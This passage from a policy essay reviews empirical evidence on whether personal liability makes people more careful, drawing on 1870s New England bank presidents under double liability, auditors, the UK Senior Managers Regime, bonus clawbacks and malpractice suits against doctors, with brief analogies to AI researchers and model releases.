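A person whose employer pays every bill may still spend years answering lawyers' questions. Black and colleagues think the main dangers for outside directors who do their job badly are lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputation. In a companion article, *Outside Director Liability: A Policy Analysis*, they argue that it can be reasonable for directors to pay almost nothing themselves in countries where concern for reputation and similar pressures keep them alert. This is plausible for people who are invited onto boards because others trust their judgement. But a lawsuit can embarrass a careful director too, so reputational damage is a less accurate punishment than one a good court would impose.

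Doctors seem to care about their records as well as their money. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, records malpractice payments made for individual doctors. Zeiler and colleagues cite evidence that the parties sometimes structure settlements to avoid a report. Some people told them that a hospital may pay the patient to drop the claim against the doctor, especially if the doctor brings in a lot of revenue. A laboratory would have a similar reason to shield a researcher whom its rivals want to hire.

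For police officers, even the indirect losses may be small. Schwartz's earlier research found that police agencies rarely gather and analyse information from the lawsuits against them. If the people who decide on promotions don't read a lawsuit, it is unlikely to hold back the officer's career. Schwartz also cites studies suggesting that the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on how officers behave.

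Many directors, by contrast, fear a payment that almost never happens. Even before the WorldCom and Enron settlements, fear of liability was a leading reason for turning down a board seat. Directors seem to greatly overestimate their risk, much as structural biologists overestimated their chance of being scooped. Liability may therefore deter more than one would expect from the number of payments, but Black and colleagues warn that too much fear can keep qualified people off boards and make directors excessively cautious. Fear of liability might likewise lead a careful researcher to refuse to certify a model, even though her employer would almost certainly pay if she were sued.

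## Did bankers and auditors take more care when their own wealth was at risk?

If an American bank failed in the 1870s, its president could lose the money he had invested in it and then as much again from his personal wealth. He could not count on an insurer or a rich employer to pay for his mistakes. Some presidents had much more to lose than others because of when they had married.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) used these wedding dates to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Presidents with less at stake borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. Their banks also lost more in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The figures here come from their 2018 working paper of the same name.

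### How a wedding date changed a banker's liability

Shareholders in national banks, which the federal government chartered, had double liability. If a bank failed, a shareholder who had invested $1,000 could lose all of it and owe up to another $1,000 to repay depositors. Between 1870 and 1879, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised these banks, demanded $6.8 million from shareholders and eventually collected 41 per cent of it.

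This rule mattered a great deal to bank presidents because they were usually large shareholders. Among about 100 presidents whose holdings are known, the average stake was 20 per cent of the bank and the median was 12 per cent. They drew a flat salary with no bonus. Their boards rarely interfered, and a government examiner wrote of one president that "his word is law".

Under the old common law, a woman's money and other movable property became her husband's when she married, so his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that let wives keep their property separate, but only women who married after the laws passed were covered. If a covered woman's husband ran a bank that failed, the Comptroller could not take her property. The laws did not protect anything a husband transferred to his wife to keep it from creditors.

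The three economists give an example in a VoxEU article. A man with $100 marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank. If the bank fails badly, the Comptroller can demand another $75. A couple who married before the new law must pay all of it and are left with $50. If they married afterwards, the Comptroller can take only the husband's remaining $25. He is then judgment-proof, although his household still has the wife's $100.

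Liability usually varies between countries or periods that also differ in many other ways. In New England, however, two presidents could run banks in the same county, in the same year and under the same regulator, but have different amounts at stake because one had married in 1850 and the other in 1860. Presidents who married after the new laws, whom Koudijs and colleagues call "protected", were about ten years younger on average. But the states passed their laws at different times and men married at different ages, so Koudijs and colleagues could compare protected and unprotected presidents of similar age. Many of the protected presidents were widowers who had remarried (45 per cent, against 11 per cent of the others), and the timing of a first wife's death has little to do with a man's willingness to make risky loans.

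### What presidents did with less to lose

Koudijs and colleagues traced 546 of the 687 men who ran New England's national banks between 1867 and 1873. They compared the banks in several ways, adjusting for location, the president's age and his age at first marriage. The table gives the range of results.

| | Average bank | Difference if the president was protected |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per $100 of capital, before the crisis | $134 | $7 to $10 more |
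| Loans above the legal limit, as a share of all loans | 6% | 3 to 4 percentage points more |
| Mortgages, as a share of all loans | 4% | 2 to 3 percentage points more |
| Profit from 1873 to 1878, as a share of capital | 26% | 3 to 5 percentage points less |
| Change in deposits, 1873 to 1878 | Almost none | 11 to 13% lower |
| Change in loans, 1873 to 1878 | About 10% fall | 7 to 11% lower |

The first row shows leverage, which is how much of other people's money a bank lends out relative to its own capital. A difference of $7 to $10 is modest, enough to move a bank from the middle of the range to about a third of the way from the top. The difference was largest where the wife's family was rich compared with the husband's, as expected if protecting her property was the cause. Leverage also rose when the same bank replaced an unprotected president with a protected one, but only by about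 $4.50 and with less statistical certainty.

Before the crisis, banks with protected presidents had no more overdue loans than other banks, but they wrote fewer of them off. Writing off a bad loan usually forced a bank to cut its dividend, while rolling it over kept the dividend going but risked a larger loss later. The difference in write-offs was only about 0.4 per cent of a bank's loans, and in several comparisons it was only marginally significant. Still, it suggests that presidents with more to lose were quicker to admit bad news, although critics of liability often fear that it makes people hide it. That may be because the presidents were liable if the bank failed, but not for reporting a loss.

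The law prohibited loans secured on real estate, and personal loans to one borrower of more than 10 per cent of a bank's paid-in capital. Both kinds were considerably more common under protected presidents, although many came to light only after the financial panic of 1873. Three banks in Providence, Rhode Island, all with protected presidents, had lent far more than the limit to the textile manufacturer A. & W. Sprague and recorded the loans as safe commercial paper. After Sprague went bankrupt, three large Rhode Island banks wrote off around 80 per cent of their loans. The presidents of the Providence banks lost their posts, but nobody prosecuted them. A bank could legally take a mortgage as extra security for a loan that had gone bad, so some of the mortgages in the table reflect poor lending rather than lawbreaking.

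Examiners normally visited once a year and could miss a great deal. In 1877 one of them praised the "excellent system" of the Farmers' & Mechanics' National Bank in Hartford, Connecticut. A year later the bank lost 30 per cent of its capital because its president had been falsifying the books. The losses in the depression are therefore important evidence, since hiding a bad loan from an examiner was easier than getting it repaid. The result for profits is not quite significant in the simplest comparison, but is significant in most of the others. Higher leverage explains only a small part of the poor performance, since adjusting for it reduced the three effects in the bottom half of the table by 6 to 13 per cent. The protected presidents had probably also chosen worse loans or responded worse to the crisis.

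Elijah Drew is the clearest individual example. He founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and owned about 15 per cent of it. He had married his second wife after the Massachusetts law passed, and she inherited $250,000 in 1873. Examiners complained repeatedly about his creative bookkeeping and low cash reserves, and he ignored their advice to stop paying dividends. In January 1877 a large borrower defaulted and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Comptroller claimed $140,000 from Drew, partly under double liability and partly because he had personally guaranteed loans, but recovered nothing. Mrs Drew had promised to support the bank to save her husband's good name, but changed her mind when she learned how much the bank had lost.

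Taking risks did not always end badly. Edwin McNeil, another protected president, lent mostly to one local railroad, although an examiner told him that this broke the rules. The railroad did well through the depression and McNeil kept collecting high dividends on his 750 shares, so a liability rule that applies only after a failure would not have affected him.

### Could riskier men have married later?

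Riskier banks may have preferred protected presidents because they expected such men to gamble, but this probably doesn't explain the results. Koudijs and colleagues looked at changes of president between 1867 and 1873 and found that larger and more highly leveraged banks were only slightly more likely to appoint protected men, and the difference was not statistically significant.

It is also unlikely that men who liked risk postponed their weddings until the law changed. Most of these marriages took place many years before the study period, so the men would have had to plan far ahead, and marriages did not bunch just after the laws passed. A third possibility is that the laws helped poorer and more ambitious men to marry rich women and become bankers, but adjusting for the wealth of both families did not change the effect on leverage. Protected presidents did report slightly less household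 wealth ($102,000 on average, against $123,000).

The comparison probably understates the effect of full exposure, because protection made no difference to some presidents. If a husband's own property could cover the whole claim, his wife's money was never at risk. Koudijs and colleagues estimate that a double liability claim would have reached the wife's share in only 50 to 55 per cent of cases. The unprotected presidents' liability was also capped at the value of their original shares, whereas a partner could lose everything.

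The results also bear on the racing problem, because most of the comparisons are between banks in the same county. Presidents whose own wealth was at risk were more careful even when some nearby bankers had less to lose, which is encouraging for a liability rule that covers only some competitors. But the study did not measure how hard the banks competed. A local bank could also survive without being first to make a loan, while a frontier developer may lose much more by coming second.

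### Did the extra caution cost anything?

Less risk is not always better, because a banker who fears losing his house might refuse to finance a promising new factory. Koudijs and colleagues therefore examined 912 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census to see which used steam power, an expensive new technology for which firms often needed credit.

Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but the share of that capital controlled by protected presidents made no difference. If liability had made bankers too timid, steam should have been more common where more of them were protected. Protected presidents also did not lend more in total. They seem to have used deposits in place of their own capital.

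This is fairly weak evidence that the caution did no economic harm. Steam is only one kind of investment, and counties with many banks were also more urban, which could explain why their factories used it. In *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?* (Waikar, 2018), Koudijs called finding the right amount of liability "a tricky problem". The depression makes the overall effect harder to judge, because banks with protected presidents cut their lending more once the losses arrived. Some of the firms that benefited from easy credit before 1873 may have suffered for it afterwards.

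Koudijs and colleagues also stress that New England's banks differed from modern ones in that no bank was big enough to expect a rescue and the government did not insure deposits, which gave depositors good reason to watch their bank. The researchers consider this a strength of their study, because personal liability made a difference even though depositors were already watching. It might matter more in a modern bank whose depositors pay no attention. But the New England presidents owned large stakes and controlled their banks almost alone. An employee with a tiny stake and one vote on a committee could be just as frightened but have much less power to change decisions.

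### Owners who did not run the bank

Double liability applied to every shareholder, whether or not they helped run the bank. Before the 1930s, some American states imposed it on shareholders of the banks they chartered and others did not, so economists can also compare whole banks. These studies have much larger samples, but they are about owners, who could influence a bank's managers only indirectly unless they were managers themselves.

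*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared around 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size during the Great Depression, using pairs of neighbouring states with different liability rules, such as New Jersey and New York. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability got into trouble 29 per cent more often than those whose shareholders had double liability. They were 20 per cent more likely to close permanently and 69 per cent more likely to be taken over, which at the time usually meant the bank was failing. The economists also used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to check that worse local conditions in the limited-liability states did not explain the difference.

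Earlier studies mostly found similar results. *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) found that banks under stricter liability held fewer risky assets between 1900 and 1915. These banks were also less likely to buy more such assets after losing money, when an owner with little left to lose might be tempted to gamble. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* reports that British banks with more of this extra liability also appear to have taken less risk between 1878 and 1912.

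The results for crises are less consistent. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. According to Aldunate and colleagues, his data show more failures under double liability in banking crises, particularly in 1930. But he used totals for whole states, which also differ in their farms, industries and luck. Aldunate and colleagues compared individual banks on either side of a border, so their result for the Depression deserves more weight.

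Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, give the best reason to doubt that double liability made bankers more careful. They argue that depositors have less reason to watch a bank if they expect its shareholders to repay them, so its managers may face less pressure to be careful. They compared banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where state-chartered banks did not. They found no sign that double liability led banks to hold more cash or capital before the Depression. During the Depression, banks without double liability lost an extra 2.75 per cent of their deposits every six months, which suggests that their depositors were more alert.

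Aldunate and colleagues instead think depositors left because the limited-liability banks were in worse condition. The two studies disagree less about the years before the crash than they appear to. Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in cash or leverage between the two groups of banks in 1928, but the limited-liability banks still failed more often later. The extra risk may have come from the quality of their loans, which those ratios do not measure, or from managers gambling after the first losses. Someone who looked only at the 1928 balance sheets would have concluded that liability had no effect.

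Leverage is an especially poor guide to a bank's caution when shareholders are liable for its debts. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* (Bodenhorn, 2014) found that leverage rose when New York and Pennsylvania adopted double liability. Lenders apparently treated the shareholders' liability as extra capital and let the banks borrow more. Banks with double liability also had fewer shareholders, each with a larger stake. That could have improved supervision, because larger shareholders have more reason to read a bank's accounts.

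Double liability disappeared after 1933. Many shareholders had been billed during the Depression for failures they had done nothing to cause, and they were angry. Congress had meanwhile created deposit insurance, which protected depositors without billing anyone after a failure. A law that makes passive investors pay can reduce risk and still be too unpopular to survive. The New England evidence suggests placing liability on the people in charge, who can act to reduce the risk and have less reason to complain.

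### Auditors and the protection of their homes

Auditors check a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The company they inspect also pays them, which creates a conflict of interest much like that of the New York garages. Accounting firms were traditionally partnerships with unlimited liability, so every partner could in principle lose their house over another partner's bad audit.

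Since 2001, British audit firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships. Their partners no longer have to pay for each other's mistakes from their personal wealth, although the firm can still lose everything it owns. In *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, Lennox and Li (2012) studied British firms that made the switch and found no evidence that the quality of audits fell.

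Firth, Mo and Wong (2012), in *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, found a different result in China, where some audit firms were partnerships with unlimited liability and others were limited companies. The partnerships were more likely to give a modified opinion, which warns investors of a problem with the accounts or the audit.

The British reform may have removed very little pressure. A large firm still had its capital, insurance and reputation at stake, and partners could still lose their careers over a bad audit. If few partners had expected to lose their homes, protecting those homes would not change much. The reform also mainly protected partners from their colleagues' mistakes. They could still face consequences for their own conduct, so the reform mostly weakened their incentive to watch each other. In China, a limited company may have had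 much less money to pay claims than a large British firm, which would make the partners' personal wealth more important.

The British study could compare the same firms before and after they changed their legal form. The Chinese study compared firms with different legal forms, which may also have differed in other ways, for example if cautious accountants preferred partnerships. More warnings also do not necessarily mean better audits, since a partner who fears a lawsuit might practise defensively and qualify an opinion on sound accounts. The Chinese result is good evidence that liability affects what auditors write, but weaker evidence that it makes them catch more errors.

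### Naming the responsible manager

After the 2008 financial crisis, British politicians complained that senior bankers could escape blame by pointing to a committee or a subordinate. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which some people now want to copy for AI companies. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms.

A person needs a regulator's approval to take one of the most senior jobs, and the firm must state in writing what that person is responsible for. The firm must also keep a map of how its senior managers' responsibilities fit together, so that no important area is left without a manager. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was in charge of the relevant area. It can discipline that manager if it proves that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably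 have taken. Parliament had intended to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped this requirement in 2016 before it took effect.

The regime partly solves the problem of shared blame, because a written statement assigns the risk to one person, who knows this in advance. British rules also forbid firms from paying a manager's regulatory fine or insuring him against it, so the fine is harder to pass on than damages in an ordinary lawsuit.

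However, regulators have publicly punished very few senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a recruit. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready for a 2018 computer migration that left many customers unable to use their accounts. Abarca's case is much closer to the invented release decision, because he had accepted assurances without checking them well enough, and had not lied or sought a personal advantage. One well-known case like his in seven years gives other managers little reason to expect the same.

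Few fines could also mean that the regime works so well that there is little to punish. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, surveyed firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 95 per cent said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own supervisor and had already spent heavily on complying. The rules also reached all banks at once, which left no obvious group of exempt British banks for comparison.

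Paperwork has clearly changed. Managers have statements, firms have maps, and many executives record their decisions in case they have to prove they acted reasonably. Some of this probably improves decisions. A manager who reads that she alone is responsible for computer systems may ask a question that a committee would have left to somebody else. But she may also collect a signed assurance from each subordinate and feel safe. To find out whether managers are taking more care or only collecting assurances, researchers would need to look at outcomes such as failed systems, hidden losses and customers' complaints, and compare managers with different amounts at stake, as Koudijs and colleagues did for New England.

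The government came to think the regime required too much administration. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed reforms intended to halve the burden, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer jobs. This need not weaken deterrence if the most powerful managers still have clear duties and face a real chance of punishment. Removing forms that nobody used would not reduce safety, but nobody has published strong evidence of which forms those are.

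### Bonuses that can disappear

Dick Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, lost a fortune when the investment bank collapsed in 2008. But according to the VoxEU article, he had taken out about $520 million in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and Lehman's creditors could not claim any of it. The following year he sold a Florida house worth $13.5 million to his wife for $100. The New England laws were meant to prevent that kind of transfer.

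A bank can defer a bonus, which means paying it over several years and cancelling the unpaid part if losses appear. It can also recover a bonus it has already paid, which is called clawback. Both may work better than a lawsuit because the bank does not have to prove a crime or search for hidden assets. Deferral also suits risks that take time to show, since a loan made in 1871 might look excellent until 1877.

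Some experimental evidence suggests that tying pay to loan losses also affects employees who own no part of the bank. Koudijs and colleagues describe a study by Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), who gave loan officers hypothetical applications and varied how they were paid. Officers who bore more of the cost of bad loans examined the applications more carefully and approved safer ones. Loan officers are in a position closer to that of laboratory researchers than bank presidents are, but these officers knew that no real customer was waiting and no rival bank was about to take the business.

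The evidence on executives is less direct. Wei and Yermack (2011) studied what happened when American companies disclosed how much they owed their chief executives in pensions and deferred pay, which executives may lose if the company goes bankrupt. Where the sums were larger, share prices fell and bond prices rose. Investors evidently expected those executives to take fewer risks, but the price changes don't show whether they did. Aldunate and colleagues also cite Van Bekkum (2016), who found less risk-taking at banks that owed their managers more in pensions and deferred pay, though this may be because careful banks prefer to pay managers that way.

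A clawback's terms determine what it deters. When Waikar wrote in 2018, American banks recovered bonuses only after clear wrongdoing such as fraud. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that makes listed companies recover executives' bonuses if they were based on accounts that later needed correcting, even if the executive was not at fault. It also forbids companies to reimburse the executives. The rule penalizes inaccurate accounts, not risk-taking, so an executive who takes an enormous risk and reports it accurately keeps the bonus.

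British regulators went further by letting banks cancel or recover pay after serious failures of risk management, and they made the most senior bankers wait up to eight years for part of a bonus. In October 2025 they cut that to four years for most of these bankers, partly to help London compete for staff. The regulators faced the same conflict between safety and competition as the racing laboratories, because a bank that holds back pay for longer than its rivals may be safer but is also a less attractive place to work.

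## Does the threat of malpractice suits make doctors safer?

British regulators have punished very few senior bankers under their new regime, but malpractice suits are common among American doctors. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites data from 2016 to 2022 in which 31 per cent of doctors had been sued at some point, although more than 70 per cent of the suits ended without a payment. Medical records are also unusually good. Birth certificates and hospital files list what the doctor did and how the patient fared, so researchers can check whether liability changed the treatment, the result or both.

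American states have changed their malpractice laws many times, mostly after claims or insurance premiums surged in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s and the early 2000s. These changes, known as tort reforms, usually make suits harder to win or less lucrative. The reforms economists have studied most are caps on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. States passed their caps in different years, so researchers can compare changes in care in a state with a new cap to changes over the same years in a state without one.

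Caps on damages leave most of a doctor's liability in place. A patient can still sue, and the insurer still pays almost everything. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, point out that insurers set a doctor's premium by her specialty and area, not by her own record. But a suit takes up her time and worries her, and hospitals can look up any payment in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Currie and MacLeod therefore expect caps to affect doctors mainly by making suits less likely, since patients have less to gain from suing.

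Fear of a malpractice suit can make doctors do too much or too little. In "positive" defensive medicine, a doctor orders unnecessary tests or treatment so that nobody can accuse her of missing something. In "negative" defensive medicine, she avoids risky procedures or patients.

### Military patients who cannot sue

The US Military Health System comes closest to removing malpractice liability. Soldiers treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue the doctors or the government. They can sue if they are treated by a civilian hospital under contract, and their spouses can sue if a military hospital injures them.

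In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) measured the gap between military and civilian hospitals for soldiers and compared it with the gap for family members and retirees, who can sue in either place. They needed the second group because the two kinds of hospital differ in many ways besides liability. As a further check, they studied closures of base hospitals, which moved soldiers from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could.

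The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Both methods suggested that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5 per cent. Diagnostic testing fell by 22 per cent. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in outcomes such as deaths and hospital readmissions.

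If doctors can drop a fifth of their tests without visible harm, many of those tests were probably defensive. But service members are healthier than most people, so missed diagnoses may be rarer among them and harder to detect in the death rate. Military doctors are also more likely to earn a salary, whereas many civilian doctors earn more when they provide more care. The comparison also assumes that, liability aside, moving from a base hospital to a civilian one would affect soldiers and their families equally. That assumption matters because the two kinds of hospital differ in quality, at least for births. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found notably better outcomes when military families had their babies off base.

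### Births and the doctor's share of the blame

Obstetricians who worry less about being sued might perform more unnecessary caesareans. A caesarean takes less of their time than waiting for a natural birth, and the fee was roughly double when Currie and MacLeod wrote. But the operation exposes the mother to infection and other surgical risks.

Currie and MacLeod tested this with a 10 per cent random sample of birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in states that had changed their laws. They compared damage caps with reforms of joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect a whole award from any one defendant. Under the reforms they studied, a patient could collect the whole award only from a defendant who bore at least half the blame.

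They describe the doctor's position with a simple formula:

doctor's expected liability = λ × expected cost of her own mistakes + (1 − λ) × expected cost of the hospital's mistakes

If λ is 1, the doctor bears the cost of only her own mistakes. If λ is lower, the hospital bears part of that cost, and she bears part of the cost of the hospital's mistakes, which she can't reduce by being careful.

Suppose taking more care would prevent a mistake in one birth out of 100, and each mistake costs $500,000 in money, time and reputation. If λ is 0.6, care saves the doctor an average of $3,000 per birth. If a reform raises λ to 1, it saves her $5,000. A doctor who values the extra effort at $4,000 per birth will take more care only after the reform. If a cap halved the cost of a mistake, care would save her at most $2,500, so she wouldn't take more care even with λ at 1.

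The formula predicts that the two kinds of reform will have opposite effects, and they did.

| | Cap on non-economic damages | Reform of joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | About 5% more | About 7% fewer |
| Preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding | 6% more | 13% fewer |
| Unpreventable complications, such as breech birth | No effect | No effect |
| Babies with a low Apgar score (a check of health at birth) | No effect | No effect |

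The reforms had no effect on unpreventable complications, which makes it more likely that doctors' behaviour explains the other effects. The timing of changes in care also supports this explanation. A new reform applied only to later injuries, and care did not change before it took effect. But when a court struck down a reform, the old rules could also apply to earlier injuries, so doctors who expected the ruling had reason to adjust in advance. Currie and MacLeod found that care changed before such rulings. Most of the laws also covered every kind of injury claim, so legislators were probably not reacting to trends in childbirth.

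The evidence on caps is weaker than the table suggests. States often adopted both kinds of reform, and the estimates for non-economic caps changed considerably when Currie and MacLeod analysed the two kinds separately. Courtemanche and Garuccio list five other studies that found no effect of caps on caesareans, either overall or in an important group of patients. Two of the five found fewer caesareans in lower-risk pregnancies. However, Frakes and Gruber reported in 2020 that military doctors who were immune from suits performed more caesareans.

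The finding that complications fell after reform of joint and several liability has stronger support. Courtemanche and Garuccio count nine results on how this reform affected the quality of obstetric care, including Currie and MacLeod's. Six show an improvement and three show no effect.

However, nobody can measure λ directly, so the explanation about the doctor's share of the blame remains partly a guess. Currie and MacLeod acknowledge that hospitals also had a reason to improve, because a hospital could avoid paying a full award by keeping its share of the blame below half. Some of the fall in complications may therefore have come from better hospital procedures. The reforms also changed how courts divided liability between doctors and hospitals that were already liable, so their effects don't show what happens when a law makes an employee personally liable for the first time.

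### More injuries after damage caps

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) gives the most direct evidence that reducing liability can harm patients. Zabinski and Black studied five states that capped non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, lists them as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. In each state, they tracked Patient Safety Indicators, measures that a federal health agency developed to count adverse events in hospital.

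Zabinski and Black found that after the caps, preventable adverse events became more common than in comparison states. The increase was in certain non-fatal events, and they found no clear change in deaths. This is roughly what one would expect if doctors and hospitals became slightly less careful, since most lapses injure patients without killing them.

Five states is a small sample, and they all acted within about two years, so another change in several of them could have affected the results. The indicators also depend on hospital records, and staff who are less afraid of lawsuits may record complications more honestly, which would make care look worse even if it had not changed. But the result agrees with Currie and MacLeod's finding on preventable complications, and it comes from a different group of patients and a later period.

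### Why most comparisons show no effect

These findings are exceptions in a large literature. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and late 2019. Most found no association between liability risk and the quality of care.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no association | Found some association |
|---|---|---|---|
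| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Obstetric outcomes | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 37 because some studies measured several outcomes. Mello and colleagues describe much of the evidence in the last column as limited. Still, over 40 per cent of the studies of obstetric outcomes and other measures found an association, compared with a quarter of the studies of deaths and none of those on readmissions. Illness strongly influences whether a patient dies or returns to hospital, so those outcomes may not reliably show how careful the doctor was.

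A count like this also doesn't distinguish between null results that suggest liability makes very little difference and those from studies with too little data to detect even a large one. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, argues that Mello and colleagues may have biased their conclusion towards no effect by combining subtle legal reforms with very different measures, such as insurance premiums and claims. It adds that doctors often have an incomplete understanding of the law and don't respond to real differences in their exposure to liability. If doctors barely know about a cap on damages, studying its effects is a poor way to test whether fear of liability changes their behaviour.

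Measuring liability by the number of claims is also a problem because bad care leads to claims. Even if liability made every doctor more careful, the worst doctors could still be sued the most. A comparison of doctors would then show that those with more claims gave worse care, and it would miss the benefit of liability.

Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, the newest, covers more than 100 findings on tort reform. They conclude that caps on non-economic damages generally reduce the amount of treatment, except in diagnostics and obstetrics, without making patients worse off. In the better-designed studies, doctors used fewer stents, heart bypasses and antibiotics after caps took effect. Similarly, Kessler and McClellan found in 1996 that elderly heart patients' hospital bills fell after tort reforms, while their death and readmission rates did not change.

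A hospital association paid for Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, and hospitals have an interest in tort reform, but the reviewers openly report results that go against that interest. Outside obstetrics, two of the better-designed studies of caps found harm. Zabinski and Black found an increase in non-fatal injuries, and Cotet found an increase in deaths from medical and surgical complications. Both outcomes reflect a doctor's carelessness more directly than a general death rate does, so these two findings should count for more than their number suggests, though they are too few to settle the matter.

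Caps may also help and harm patients at the same time. Several studies in the review found that caps attracted doctors to a state or kept them there, which could save lives in places with too few doctors. If each doctor also became slightly less careful, average patient outcomes might not change. That would be a reasonable argument for a cap as health policy, but it wouldn't show that liability had no effect on care.

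Changing what the law expects of doctors may affect the quality of care more than changing what they pay. States can judge a doctor by the usual practice in her own area or hold her to a national standard. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found some evidence that treatment improved when states moved to a more demanding standard. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio's summary, the improvement was in areas where care had been relatively poor, and care hardly changed where it was already good. Frakes and Jena did not find that care deteriorated when states lowered the standard or capped damages. Doctors who have learned better practices may keep using them.

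Liability generally affects how much doctors do more reliably than how well they do it, although even the effect on quantity depends on the treatment. For instance, military doctors ordered fewer tests when patients could not sue, but one study found that spending on imaging rose after caps on damages took effect. A doctor can order another scan in a minute, but to make fewer mistakes she may need more time, better-trained colleagues or knowledge that she lacks, and a lawsuit doesn't provide these.

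### What doctors do after a lawsuit

Studies of state laws average over all doctors, most of whom have not been sued recently. Other researchers have followed individual doctors after they were accused of malpractice.

In *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (2021), Carroll, Cutler and Jena studied emergency doctors in Florida. A quarter of them faced at least one allegation between 2005 and 2013, according to NBER's *Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* (2021). After an allegation, doctors oversaw 9 per cent fewer discharges and spent 5 per cent more on treatment per discharge.

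The change was about the same whether the claim ended in a payment or the patient dropped it, so being accused seems to have mattered more than whether the claim succeeded. The doctors also became more cautious about conditions unrelated to the allegation, whereas a doctor who had learned from a missed heart attack would presumably look harder for heart attacks in particular.

Fear explains doctors' reactions to malpractice suits better than money does. In *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, Fang, Li and Xiang (2025) examined suits in a Chinese city and found that doctors responded similarly whether their hospital won or lost. They responded far more strongly when a colleague was violently attacked, which created no legal liability for them. Fang and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract of the study that doctors rejected high-risk patients after a suit but returned to their old habits within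 eight weeks. Chinese and American doctors work under different laws, but the Florida doctors also reacted to accusations for which they paid no damages.

A doctor who turns away a high-risk patient for fear of a lawsuit improves her own record, because that patient can no longer die in her care. The patient may be worse off with another doctor or with none. Someone who counted only the deaths in her care would conclude that the threat of a lawsuit had made her safer.

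Lawsuits could also protect patients by removing the most dangerous doctors from practice. *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) followed 480,894 American doctors by linking their billing records to the National Practitioner Data Bank. About 89 per cent had no paid claims between 2003 and 2015. The 2.3 per cent with two or more accounted for nearly 39 per cent of paid claims.

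Doctors with one paid claim had 9 per cent higher odds of leaving medicine than doctors with none, and doctors with five or more had 45 per cent higher odds. Yet 92.8 per cent of those with five or more continued to practise. This is presumably the share who continued from one year to the next, since about 22 per cent of all the doctors in the study stopped at some point during its eight years.

Studdert and colleagues found no evidence that doctors with many claims moved to another state or city to escape their past, a long-standing fear. The Data Bank may have helped prevent this, because hospitals must check it before they let a doctor work there. But doctors with five or more claims had 2.39 times the odds of moving into solo practice. A hospital or group may have pushed some of them out. Solo practice isn't necessarily worse, but a doctor who works alone has fewer colleagues to notice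 her mistakes. Doctors with five or more claims also treated 11 per cent fewer patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

Patients don't seem to avoid doctors who have been sued. Smith (2025), in *Does Your Reputation Precede You?*, studied how patients in Florida chose surgeons for knee and hip replacements. Having been sued made a surgeon only about a quarter of a percentage point less likely to be chosen, and it made no difference whether the surgeon had successfully defended the suit. Many doctors may therefore overestimate how much a lawsuit will harm their reputation, at least with patients.

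### The same test as caution and as waste

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with headaches that are almost certainly harmless. A doctor who fears a lawsuit scans all of them at $500 each and finds one dangerous bleed she would otherwise have missed. The scans cost $500,000 and save one life.

A researcher studying spending would record $500,000 of extra testing. Another studying deaths might find four among these patients and five in a similar group without scans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would probably conclude that the scans were defensive medicine, because spending rose and outcomes did not measurably improve. But American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the scans were well worth the money. If the doctor had needed to scan 100,000 people to find one bleed, at a cost of $50 million, most of the scanning would have been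 waste by the same standard.

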